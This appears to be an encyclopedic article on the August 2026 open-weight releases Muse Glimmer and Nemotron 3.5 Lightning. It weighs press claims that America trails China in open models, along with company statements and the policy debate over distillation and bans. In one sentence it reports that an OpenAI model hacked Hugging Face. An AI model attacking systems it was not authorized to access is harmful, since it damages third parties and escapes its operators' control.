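# Muse Glimmer and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning: the August 2026 open-weight releases and the claim that America is catching up to China

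## Open-weight models and the American and Chinese positions before August 2026

Muse Glimmer and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to answer questions and write prose and computer code. Meta, the company behind Facebook, released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, and the chipmaker Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning the next day. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own hardware. Both have 30 billion parameters, a small number for 2026.

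Commentators, including the Indian broadcaster WION, described Muse Glimmer and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning as an American admission of trailing China's leading open-weight models. This description implies that American open-weight models trail the Chinese leaders and that the releases aim to close the gap. It also implies that Meta and Nvidia conceded that they trail by making the releases. Both claims are based on the previous three years, when Chinese companies took the lead in open-weight models, which Meta had done much to popularize.

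### Weights, licences and model size

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them step by step until the model can predict how a text continues. The weights then determine what the model writes in response to any input. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often parts of words.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on private servers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their most capable GPT and Claude models. Customers send text and get text back through an app or a programming interface (API) that connects the model to their own software, and the developer sets the price and the rules. An open-weight model comes as a set of files. Whoever has the files can run the model without sending data to the developer, train it further on their own material (fine-tuning), and keep using it if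 the developer changes its plans. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of Chinese open-weight models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), argues that for many users these advantages outweigh a small deficit in performance.

Open-source software, strictly defined, comes with its human-readable source code and a licence to use, change and share it for any purpose. Weights are not source code. Someone who has them can run and alter the model but cannot tell from them what texts it learned from, or repeat the training. Many people therefore reserve "open-source AI" for releases that include the training data and code, which Meinhardt and colleagues note are uncommon. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the Stanford computer scientist James Landay advises caution about adopting models whose origins outsiders cannot fully examine. Executives, politicians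 and journalists mostly ignore the distinction and usually mean open-weight models when they say "open source" AI.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so the computation it needs grows with its full size. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The parameters it uses for one token are its active parameters. They largely determine how much computation each token needs, although the computer still has to store the whole model.

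Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Developers routinely distill their own models, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed.

Quantization means storing weights with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the memory for the weights to about a quarter, usually with some loss of accuracy.

### From Llama to Muse Spark, 2023 to April 2026

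Meta released its first Llama models in 2023, and Llama made open-weight language models popular. Chinese developers were then in a weak position. In October 2022 the US government had restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and a month later OpenAI's ChatGPT showed how far ahead American language models were. Many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly championed openness, and in 2024 he published an essay titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward".

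The turning point came on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup that had grown out of a hedge fund, released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. Its capability and the efficiency of its development alarmed investors so much that Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of value of any company in US stock market history. R1 was not the best model for every purpose, but Meinhardt and colleagues say it appealed to users because it was free to use and adapt, fairly cheap to run, and good enough for a great deal of work. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller dense models, some based on Meta's Llama 3 and others on Qwen, from the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

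Meta's next release, Llama 4, came out in April 2025. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that critics widely dismissed it as a dud. Meta later admitted that it had used specialized, unreleased versions of the model to raise some of the published benchmark scores. That spring and summer, three other Chinese developers released strong open-weight models. The figures below, which include R1 for comparison, come from Meinhardt and colleagues.

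| Model | Developer | First release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | MIT |
| Qwen3 (largest version) | Alibaba | 29 April 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 11 July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | modified MIT |
| GLM-4.5 (largest version) | Z.ai, formerly Zhipu | 28 July 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | MIT |

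All four are mixture-of-experts models. The design, which did not originate in China, suited companies that had trouble getting advanced chips because it gets more performance out of a given amount of computation. The licences also mattered, because MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone use, modify and redistribute a model, including for profit, whereas DeepSeek had still limited large-scale commercial use of its V3 model in December 2024. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's most vocal advocates of closed models, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. By September, Qwen had passed Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them.

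Meta was meanwhile becoming more cautious about open models. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang as its chief AI officer, and put him in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. That summer Meta indicated that it would be more "careful" about open-sourcing its models, which Jiang, in *Meta changes course on open-source AI as China pushes ahead*, interpreted as a retreat from Zuckerberg's essay of the year before. The article also cites the computer scientist Andrew Ng's observation that the best closed models still came from American laboratories, while the best open ones were mostly Chinese. The claim that America is catching up concerns only open models, so an American company could trail in those and still be well ahead overall.

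Wang's unit released its first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model on 8 April 2026. Meta offered it through the Meta AI app and website, and gave selected users a private preview of the API (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). Kahn judged this more restrictive than the access Meta's rivals gave to their paid models, which any customer could connect to. Meta acknowledged that the model still had gaps in coding and in long agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps and uses tools such as search, files or code.

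According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), however, Meta said at the launch that it hoped to open-source later versions, and Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models. This matters for the admission claim because Muse Glimmer's existence alone cannot show that Meta was reacting to the Chinese release that caused the greatest alarm in the United States. Meta had announced its intention to release an open-weight Muse model three months before that release and four months before Muse Glimmer.

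By mid-2026, OpenAI and Google both offered families of open-weight models, though they kept their most capable models closed. The American startup Thinking Machines Lab released its first open-weight model, Inkling, on 15 July. But no American developer was willing to publish the weights of a model near the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence.

### Kimi K3 and the alarm of July 2026

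American unease about Chinese open-weight models was already high at the start of that week. Cursor, a popular American coding tool, had acknowledged in March that one of its main products ran on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In June Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which software developers in many countries adopted as a cheaper and nearly equal alternative to the top American models. On 15 July the chief technology officer of Palantir, an American data-analysis company, called the rise of Chinese open models an economic threat, and Semafor's *US grapples with rise of Chinese open-source AI* (2026) described him as one of many executives voicing concern.

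Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup that Yang Zhilin founded in 2023, released Kimi K3 the next day, Thursday 16 July. The model was available immediately through Moonshot's products and API, and the company promised to release the weights by 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives the size as 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times that of Kimi K2 and the largest of any open-weight model up to then. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that selects 16 of its 896 experts for each token. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters, the number used for each token, which is more than three times Muse Glimmer's total.

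In its launch post, Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed the two strongest closed models overall, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but said it beat the other models the company had tested. A more widely reported result came from Arena, a platform where people compare the outputs of models without knowing which is which. Arena ranked K3 first for front-end coding, which is writing the parts of a website or app that users see. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5.

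Much of the shock came from the timing. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had not expected a Chinese laboratory to approach the best American models for another six months, and that Elon Musk had suggested the first quarter of 2027. On the Friday after the launch, shares in TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, fell 7%, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9%. By early afternoon in New York, Nvidia was down 1.2% and Meta more than 2.4%. These falls are weak evidence of what investors thought of K3, because chip shares had begun to sell off before the launch. Z.ai, a Chinese competitor of Moonshot, had one of the steepest falls, almost 30%, so investors do not seem to have been simply betting on China against America.

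Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* made the boldest claim, that America's commanding lead was gone. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that put China six to twelve months behind. The article also acknowledged that forthcoming models from OpenAI and Anthropic could restore some of the lead. Axios' earlier *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) had warned that first benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliably K3 did everyday work. *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the technology analyst Patrick Moorhead, who called the response an overreaction like the one to DeepSeek.

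Several of the commentators had positions to defend. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI and opposes regulating it, blamed obstacles to new data centres, state-level AI rules and proposals for federal approval of powerful models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser by then at OpenAI, accepted that K3 was a strong model and more than a copy of American ones. He expected the Trump administration to discourage American companies from using Chinese models by warning of hidden risks. Gavin Baker, an investor, thought K3 might hurt Anthropic and OpenAI and help nearly every other company in the world. All three appear in The Standard's *Chinas Kimi K3 rattles US AI industry*. Baker's point complicates the idea of a race between countries, because cheap, capable weights threaten companies that sell access to closed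 models but help those that build products on top of models.

White House officials said that Moonshot had used distillation to take the capabilities of Anthropic's most powerful model, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Anthropic had accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of the same practice in February. Beijing has called such accusations groundless. If the officials were right, K3 would be weaker evidence that China can reach the frontier unaided. This would make little difference to developers choosing a model, because K3 was equally capable and downloadable either way.

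Within about three days of the launch, demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company stopped accepting new subscriptions. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, sees this shortage as a practical reason to give weights away. He told Scientific American that other companies can then run the model on hardware that Moonshot could not buy, which spreads Moonshot's influence further than its own servers would allow. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access.

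The weights for Kimi K3 followed on 27 July. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to language models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. The licence is more restrictive than those of 2025. Companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot to use K3 commercially if their group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Willison credits Moonshot for calling the release "open weight" and never "open source".

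Muse Glimmer came out exactly two weeks later, from the company that had popularized open-weight models and then kept its newest one closed. Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning within a day. After the events of July, almost any American open-weight release was likely to be seen as a response to China. But K3 has about 93 times as many parameters as either model. Its weights, already quantized to 4 bits, take up 1.56 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, while 30 billion parameters stored at 4 bits need about 15 gigabytes.

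## What the news coverage claimed

Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, along with a long essay by Zuckerberg in favour of American open models. Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning the next day. WION described the two releases as an American admission. The Next Web, a technology news site, published the most detailed argument of that kind on 12 August, but the argument concerned only Nvidia. Most other outlets also wrote about one company at a time, and they disagreed about whom Meta was trying to catch.

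### Reports on Meta

Reuters made the plainest statement about China. The first version of its story, published by the Bahraini site GDN Online, called Chinese startups the leaders in open-weight models. It said Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash rivalled the top American systems, and added that the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were closed. The passage compared Chinese open models with American closed ones. Muse Glimmer was the only American open model it mentioned, and it gave no scores. Readers could reasonably infer that no American open model was as good as K3, but Reuters presented no evidence for this.

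Reuters gave a different reason for Muse Glimmer, reporting that Meta wanted to meet demand for AI that runs on people's own devices. It also linked the growing interest in open weights to businesses' worries about rising AI bills and recent security incidents, which do not depend on which country leads. Hugging Face, which an OpenAI model hacked in July, used a Chinese open-weight model for its defence because closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

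BNN Bloomberg in Canada ran the same Reuters story as *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), and The Kathmandu Post in Nepal ran a longer version under the same title (2026). The sentence about China's lead in all three places was one agency's judgment, so its repetition isn't evidence of a consensus.

Agence France-Presse (AFP), another news agency, was more cautious. Its report, which the South African broadcaster eNCA ran as *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026), said that advanced and cheaper Chinese open models had spurred American companies to cut prices and build cheaper models of their own. It did not say that American open models were worse. It described Meta's heavy spending on AI as an attempt to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

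Fortune covered Meta's rivalries with both Chinese and American companies. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, wrote that Zuckerberg presented open models as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models were getting "uncomfortably close to the American frontier". In this account, China is catching up to America. Nolan also suggested that Meta was trying to reassure investors and regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) also ran the article under a second headline, about Zuckerberg's battle against Chinese rivals. Neither headline mentioned Meta's difficulties against American competitors.

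Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) opened with Meta's difficulties, calling its AI strategy "struggling". It interpreted Zuckerberg's essay as an effort to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied the US government for help against Chinese open-weight models and large-scale distillation.

Analytics India Magazine described Meta as trying to win developers back from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, according to *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026), a summary on the website of the industry body OpenUK. This is a more modest aim than matching those models in capability. OpenUK's chief executive, Amanda Brock, pointed out that Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence has no commercial restrictions, unlike Llama's. Kimi K3's licence restricts large companies that sell access to models. Some developers might choose Muse Glimmer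 for its licence terms, or because it fits on their computer, even though K3 is far more capable.

Several outlets also wrongly presented the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's most advanced model, as already public, which made Meta's release look like a more direct answer to K3 than it was. Meta had only promised to publish those weights when it released Muse Glimmer. Ars Technica reported that this would happen in the next few weeks, and The Kathmandu Post called it a plan. But International Business Times' *Meta Shares Rise After Open Sourcing a Powerful AI* (2026) described the release as complete in its headline and as a future event in its summary. A machine-written summary of AI Business' *Meta and Nvidia Launch Open-Source AI Models to Compete with Chinese Labs* (2026) listed Muse Spark 1.2 among the models already released. The only new Meta weights available to download in August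 were those of Muse Glimmer, which was designed for a single graphics card. Mousicos' *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, and Challenges China* (2026) reported an open-weight Muse Spark in October.

### Reports on Nvidia

Trade publications mostly described Nemotron 3.5 Lightning by the work Nvidia intended it for. Campus Technology's *Nvidia Releases Nemotron 3.5 Lightning Open AI Model* (2026) called it a fast workhorse for long-running AI agents and contrasted it with an all-purpose model for answering questions. Constellation Research's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 3.5 Lightning as US open model momentum picks up* linked the release to Muse Glimmer and said in passing, without offering measurements, that American open models were lagging behind Chinese ones.

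The Next Web's *Nvidia is building a trillion-parameter open model* concluded that Nvidia's ambition was "catch-up, not leadership". It acknowledged that Lightning was a real and genuinely open product, since Nvidia had published training data and recipes as well as weights. Its main evidence, however, was a report by the technology publication The Information that Nvidia was building another model, Nemotron 4, with more than a trillion parameters, to compete with the best open models in the world. The article said that Nemotron 4 would still be smaller than the leading Chinese open models, and that Nvidia was behind China "on its own account".

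This last step is weak because The Next Web quoted no statement in which Nvidia said it was behind. It combined a press report about Nemotron 4's size with the known size of Kimi K3 and treated the difference as Nvidia's own assessment. The Information's headline, *Why Nvidia Is Trying To Develop The World’s Best Open-Source AI Models*, describes a larger ambition than catching up. A company trying to build the best open model presumably does not think it has one yet, so the report supports the view that Nvidia saw room to improve, but it is not a public concession that Nvidia was behind.

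Nvidia compared Lightning with Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and, according to The Next Web, with no American open model. The article took this as a sign that Qwen was the model to beat at that size, which is a fair inference about Nvidia's view of the competition. But Nvidia used the comparison to claim an advantage, reporting that Lightning finished a set of agent tasks 30% faster than Qwen at similar accuracy. The Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *엔비디아 라이트닝, 동급 지능을 4분의 1 크기로 구현*, did compare Lightning with an American model, describing it as matching the intelligence of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b at a quarter of the size.

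The article was out of date on a smaller point. It said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed the July industry letter urging Washington to support open weights. More than two weeks earlier, Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) had reported that Google and OpenAI signed during the weekend after the letter was published, which left Anthropic as the only one of the three that had not. Their signatures weaken the picture of Nvidia standing against a closed American industry.

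### Chatham House and the Chinese editorials

Commentators on international politics were mainly interested in what the models might mean for the two countries. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), which the London foreign-policy institute published on 13 August, said that Nvidia was "breaking the US pattern" of closed models. That pattern already had several exceptions, including Meta's Llama models and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. Nvidia itself had announced the open Nemotron 3 family in 2025, including Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same total and active parameter counts as Lightning. Chatham House was right in a narrower sense, because the American companies with the most capable models kept them closed.

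Chatham House declined to name a leader, writing that it was hard to judge whether China or the United States had the better strategy because the two were "running very different races". Its article opened with Chinese models catching up to American ones, a day after The Next Web had written of Nvidia catching up to China. The two claims are compatible because Chatham House counted closed models, whereas The Next Web counted only open ones. Chatham House also noted a domestic threat to China's position. The Financial Times had reported that Chinese agencies were discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to let foreign users download the companies' model weights.

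On the same day, the state-run China Daily published *Open-source genie to be let out of bottle* (2026), an editorial that advised Chinese companies to read Zuckerberg's essay as a "warning shot". It said that the United States was preparing a serious effort in open models and that competition would get tougher. It claimed that Chinese models were ahead in use, citing reports that they held the top five places worldwide by API call volume. The editorial also called Zuckerberg's enthusiasm for openness self-serving and said Llama 4's poor reception had given Meta a reason to change its story, but it did not mention Nvidia.

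The Global Times, a nationalist newspaper under the Communist Party's People's Daily, was closer to triumphant in an editorial of 25 August, republished by People's Daily Online as *Nvidia wants to 'copy China's homework' and we welcome it* (2026). The "homework" was the strategy of releasing open models. The editorial responded to Nvidia's $6 billion agreement with the startup Poolside, which came after both August releases, and did not mention Muse Glimmer or Lightning. It still named chip sales as Nvidia's primary motive. A day earlier, the newspaper's reporter Tao (2026), in *Nvidia’s $6b open-weight push highlights China’s AI pressure*, quoted the Chinese analyst Chen Jing, who saw the agreement as a "strategic adjustment under competitive pressure" and doubted that thinking in the American industry had fundamentally changed.

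### Three claims that need different evidence

WION's description implies three claims: that American open-weight models trail Chinese ones, that the August releases are meant to close the gap, and that the companies concede they trail. The coverage often treats these as a single claim, but a company can trail without trying to catch up, and it can compete with a Chinese model without thinking its own is worse.

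| Source | American open models trail | The releases are meant to close the gap | The companies concede that they trail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters, in The Kathmandu Post | Yes | Gives demand for AI on personal devices as Meta's aim | Quotes Zuckerberg on foreign laboratories' advantages, without calling it a concession |
| AFP, in eNCA | Not stated | Says Chinese models spurred American companies to build cheaper ones | Not stated |
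| Fortune, by Nolan | Not stated | Yes for Meta, which also had American rivals in mind | Not stated |
| Constellation Research | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| The Next Web | Yes | Yes, but mainly about Nemotron 4 | Yes, for Nvidia |
| Chatham House | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| China Daily | Yes in use | Yes for Meta | Not stated |
| Global Times, in People's Daily Online | Implied | Yes, but about the Poolside agreement | Not stated |

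The best way to tell whether American open models trail Chinese ones is to test both on the same tasks. The answer may depend on model size, since a country could have the best model for a laptop but not for a data centre. The measures in the coverage are poor substitutes for such tests. The Next Web relied on parameter counts, but if 송's comparison of Lightning with gpt-oss-120b is right, a model can match one four times its size. China Daily used API calls, which measure use and so also depend on price. Chatham House cited a test ranking in which Kimi K3 came third behind two Claude models, but that ranking compares K3 with closed models and leaves out American open ones.

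News coverage is good evidence of how people received the releases. By mid-August, journalists in several countries regarded China as the natural comparison for an American open model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) had already described American companies on 18 July as "scrambling to fight back", and gave Nvidia's expanding Nemotron family as one example. Because journalists were telling this story before Muse Glimmer and Lightning came out, its repetition in August is little evidence about either model, and it cannot establish which country is ahead, however many outlets repeat it.

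Meta and Nvidia's stated reasons, the timing of their work, and what they chose to build are all evidence of whether they meant to close a gap. Meta promised open Muse models in April, and Lightning is descended from Nemotron 3 Nano. Both facts count against a sudden reaction to Kimi K3, but neither rules out a slower response to Chinese competition. The choice of 30 billion parameters suggests that the companies were competing for work on personal computers and for routine agent tasks, where K3 is too large or too expensive to be the obvious rival.

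Only the companies' own statements could show that they had made a concession like the one Moonshot made about the best closed models when it launched Kimi K3. The closest statement in the August coverage is Zuckerberg's remark, quoted by Reuters, that foreign laboratories "currently hold several advantages" in open models. He was talking about restrictions on training data, and he was not speaking for Nvidia.

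## What Meta and Nvidia said about China and why they release models

Neither Meta nor Nvidia announced in August 2026 that its models trailed Chinese ones. Zuckerberg came close to conceding that American open models as a group were behind, and he blamed American policy. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said more directly in July 2025 that China had the best open reasoning models in the world. Both men were also arguing for policies that would help their companies, which weakens their statements as evidence.

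### Zuckerberg's essay

Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, on the day Muse Glimmer came out, but he never mentioned the model. His main subject was concentrated power, which Chan and Ortutay (2026) also emphasized in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would be dangerous if only one company, government or AI system had it, because nobody else could keep its owner in check. He asked readers to imagine a court in which only one side had a superintelligent lawyer. That side could win even when it was wrong, but trials would become fairer if everyone had one.

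This argument supports open weights only in part. Weights that anyone can download take control away from the developer, but Zuckerberg also counted free or cheap access to Meta's own products as spreading power, and he promised to release only "some open source models". Elsewhere in the essay, he wrote that the most dangerous scenario was one in which leading laboratories trained powerful models and kept them for themselves. At the time, Muse Spark was available only through Meta.

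Zuckerberg named China only when he discussed construction. He wrote that countries like China were adding more than a gigawatt of nuclear capacity every other week, and that building infrastructure was harder in the United States. He assumed that the United States led in AI overall and worried about losing that lead. He argued that even a two-month advantage was very valuable, and that delaying American releases by a month could in some cases give the lead away.

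He was less confident about open models. He said foreign laboratories held "several advantages" because American ones had to obey many additional restrictions on training data. He did not specify the restrictions. He wrote that Washington had to remove this friction "if we want American open source models to lead over time". He also objected to rules that would keep people from using the leading open models, whatever their origin, which suggests that he thought some of them were foreign.

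These passages are an implied concession about American open models in general. Zuckerberg did not write that Meta's models were worse than anyone else's or that Muse Glimmer was meant to catch up with a Chinese model. He also did not mention DeepSeek or Moonshot, though Nolan named both when summarizing his argument. His clearest admission about Meta was that it would "resume" releasing open models now that its new AI unit was running, which concedes a pause but not that Meta was behind.

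The other barrier he named was opposition to distillation. He wrote that some people had tried to present the practice as harmful, but that developers should be free to learn from anything they can observe, and that the United States would not lead in open models if it restricted itself.

Zuckerberg had already made part of this case in a July interview with the Financial Times. Neate (2026), in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg warns US shouldn't ban Chinese AI models*, reported that he said American companies should look systematically for the bottlenecks that held them back. According to OODA Loop's *Mark Zuckerberg says US should not ban Chinese AI*, he also warned of "regulatory capture" by American frontier laboratories, in which companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Nolan also mentions an opinion piece by Zuckerberg in the Wall Street Journal that month, and describes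 the whole effort as a coordinated media campaign. Meta had planned since April to release open Muse models, but the interview came less than two weeks after Kimi K3, when Washington was debating what to do about Chinese models. K3 may have influenced how Meta presented Muse Glimmer more than whether Meta built it.

### Nvidia's launch post and Huang's remarks

Kari Briski, the Nvidia vice-president in charge of generative AI software for businesses, announced Lightning on the company's blog in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and NeMo Switchyard* (2026). She presented it as a successor to Nemotron 3 Nano and justified it by speed, cost and customers' wish to control where their AI runs. She described systems in which a large model plans a job and smaller models such as Lightning carry out the routine steps. Her two examples of the large model were OpenAI's GPT-5.6, one of the best closed models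 in the world, and Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia's biggest open model. Naming the two together suggests that Nvidia did not mean to concede weakness.

Huang has spoken more freely about China. At a trade fair in China in July 2025, he said that the country had produced "the best open reasoning models in the world today", according to Benzinga's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Says China Leads In Open-Source AI*. He singled out DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. His remark implies that American open reasoning models were behind, which makes it the strongest public support for the admission claim. But he made it thirteen months before Lightning came out, on stage with the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, in a country where Nvidia wanted to sell chips.

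Huang praised Chinese models again on 21 July 2026, five days after the launch of K3. "These Chinese models are excellent," he told Axios in the interview for *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), and he insisted that American companies should be allowed to use them. According to a third-party summary of the interview, he also saw no possibility of China overtaking American companies. Nvidia also has less to lose than Meta from praising Chinese models, because people can run those models on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has promoted an AI agent from the search company Perplexity that runs on one of Nvidia's small desktop computers with a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. A variant based on Lightning was to follow.

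According to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아, '1조 파라미터' 네모트론4 AI 모델 개발*, a Korean article based on The Information's report about Nemotron 4, Nvidia concluded in early 2025 that American open models were far behind China's leaders. If that is accurate, it is better evidence of Nvidia's beliefs than Huang's speeches, since the company was not trying to persuade anyone. However, the account is second-hand, and the conclusion predates Lightning by well over a year.

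The Next Web went further and wrote that Nvidia was building towards a model size China had passed first, "and saying so in its own briefing", but the article cites no briefing. It drew on a report by The Information, which relied on people working on the project, according to Reuters' *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026). 张's *万亿参数！英伟达被曝正在开发新一代AI，目标直指全球顶尖开源模型*, the fullest account of that report, also attributes the figure of at least one trillion parameters to several employees. It quotes an email from Briski, who wrote that Nvidia invests in Nemotron because every company and country needs access to frontier open models.

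张 reports that Nemotron 4 would be much smaller than the top Chinese open models, but that Nvidia emphasized compression techniques that help smaller models outperform larger ones. Nvidia seems to have answered the comparison by arguing that size does not determine quality, which is not the same as admitting that it was behind. Martindale (2026) reports in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* that the company introduced Nemotron 4 Super in December with the slogan "own your own intelligence", which again appealed to customers' wish for control.

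### The July letter

On 24 July, Nvidia, Meta and 23 other companies and organizations made the case for open models in a joint letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Huang promoted it in his first post on X. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) identifies Kimi K3 as the trigger for the campaign. The signatories did not mention China or any Chinese company in the letter.

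They argued that the United States should judge its leadership by how widely AI spreads through the economy, not by a single frontier model. With open weights, they wrote, a business can use a cheap specialized model for most work, pay for a frontier model only when it needs one, and avoid depending on a single supplier. They accepted that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'. They asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

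The signatories hoped to "extend American technological leadership", which assumes that the United States already leads. They also warned that a strong American ecosystem was not guaranteed, but a country that leads can still fear being overtaken, so the letter does not establish that they thought the United States was behind. Fortune (2026) inferred from the letter that they had a different fear, that open-weight models would not be preserved.

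Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) reported that day that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all missing from the first list. By 3 August, the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 names, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic was still missing, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called it the only frontier laboratory to have declined.

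A missing signature on the August list is poor evidence that a company opposes open weights. Thinking Machines Lab did not sign either, yet it developed the open-weight model Inkling and was a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July to promote open models, according to Axios.

A signature is also poor evidence of enthusiasm. Days before OpenAI signed, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed it alongside Anthropic in opposition to open-model advocates. The other signatories included France's Mistral, Germany's Siemens and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. A text that all these companies could accept reveals little about how Nvidia or Meta rated their own models.

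### The case for limits, and the dispute over distillation

Critics suspected Anthropic of defending its income from closed models. One of them, quoted by The Next Web, wrote that open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, but would not stop a hostile government from building powerful AI or a criminal from misusing a downloaded model.

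Amodei wanted three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He thought open models might be riskier because nobody can reliably monitor their use or withdraw them. He rejected the signatories' assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as a possible counterexample. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing defences would take years.

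The same objection applies to Zuckerberg's idea of a balance of power, which works only if people can defend themselves about as easily as others can attack them. Zuckerberg acknowledged there were few precedents for judging biological risk. He proposed controlling harmful materials and speeding up the approval of treatments. He would change course if harmful cases began to emerge, whereas Amodei wanted to test for the danger before release.

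Amodei argued that distillation lets Chinese developers partly make up for the chips they cannot buy, because it needs much less computing power than training a model from scratch. He said they can come within a few months of the American frontier this way, but that distillation alone will not take them past it. Washington was considering penalties. According to To Vima, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions or be placed on the Entity List, which restricts access to American technology.

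Huang took the opposite view. He said in remarks reported by Quartz (2026) that learning from AI and other sources of knowledge is "fundamental to intelligence". The July letter took a middle position, defending distillation as a common technique while accepting that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models called for targeted legal measures. Amodei endorsed that last point. The remaining dispute is over where legitimate learning ends, for instance whether a developer may collect a competitor's answers in bulk to train a rival model. Zuckerberg's principle seems to allow this.

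| Question | Zuckerberg's essay | The July letter | Amodei's reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricting Chinese open models | Against | Against premature limits on any open model | Against a ban |
| Distillation | Protect the freedom to learn from anything observable | Protect ordinary use, act against unlawful extraction | Act against industrial-scale operations |
| Chip exports to China | Keep the controls | Not discussed | No sales of powerful chips, and a crackdown on smuggling |
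| Checks before release | Early government access to unfinished models, without a rigid timetable | Protections tied to demonstrated harms | Mandatory tests for sufficiently capable models |

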